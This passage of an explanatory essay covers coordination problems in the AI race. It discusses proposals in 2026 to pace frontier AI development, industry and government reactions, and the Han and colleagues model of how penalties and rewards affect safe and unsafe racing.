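If people cut corners because they fear falling behind, a remedy has to apply to all the rivals at once. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI research. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's own pause the next month suggests that a company may be willing to stop alone for a short time, though Gao may be right about longer pauses.

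On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

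The evaluators matter to the later steps because they could check whether companies were keeping an agreement. As in the worked example, each rival could gain by secretly going fast, so the others have little reason to trust its promise to slow down unless they can verify it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

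The plan faced obstacles. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* also questions how investors hoping for profits would react. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, although OpenAI later said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety. Chinese companies were close behind, and President Trump rejected a slowdown.

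Amodei thought the easiest agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show how fast a company's research is going.

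On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI has since cited the accord as a reason for admitting its four assessors. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the terms amount to pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. The accord therefore provided for some of the checking Amodei wanted but not the slower pace, and in November he called for a law that would include speed limits.

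A common speed limit would also tend to keep the companies in their current order, which suits the leader but may make a company in fourth place less willing to sign. The limit would reduce the fear that a rival will get far ahead, but a company could still win prestige later by being first.

### When penalties and rewards backfire

Governments and competitors can also change what each racer gains from being careless. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race in which safe players move at speed 1 and unsafe players at a higher speed, *s*. Unsafe players also avoid the cost of precautions, but if they win, they have a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. The final prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter.

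If everyone is unsafe, the players reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They are better off as a group being safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That does not mean they will be safe. A safe player shares the prize with a safe rival but gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. Someone who meets both kinds equally often therefore wins three times as much by being unsafe, before allowing for speed and disaster. As players copy whoever does well, safety tends to spread only when

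*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If *s* is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, haste benefits the players as a group. Above 78%, they tend to become safe without help. Between the two, they would all do better to be safe but tend to become unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let safe players penalise unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The penalty also slows whoever imposes it. In the middle range of risk, it generally reduces unsafe behaviour, even when it slows both players equally. But when the risk is below 33%, a penalty that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little can stop players from rushing when rushing would have made them better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

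A reward speeds up a safe rival, for example by giving it knowledge or staff. Rewards do not cause over-regulation in the model, but they usually work less well than penalties in the middle range. They do better only when they are large and the giver loses much less than the receiver gains. Safe players who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so generosity tends to die out. A government could avoid this problem by providing the rewards itself, perhaps as computing power for companies that pass outside tests.

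Because these penalties and rewards change a player's speed, they could work on someone who wants glory as well as on someone who wants money. Helping a careful company move faster gives it a better chance of being first. A fine would have much less effect on a rich founder who mainly wants the credit.

Han and colleagues recommend penalties when the risk is known to be high, and consider rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown. Their case for rewards is weaker for AI than for many other products, because the disaster in their model harms only the unsafe winner. If it also harmed other companies and the public, society would be better off if companies took precautions even at risks well below 33%, and many penalties that look like over-regulation in the model would be worth imposing.

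California is trying a form of penalty. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But if companies expect to pay for every incident they record, they may record fewer. The aviation scheme avoids this by protecting people who report their own mistakes, unless they commit a crime or cause an accident.
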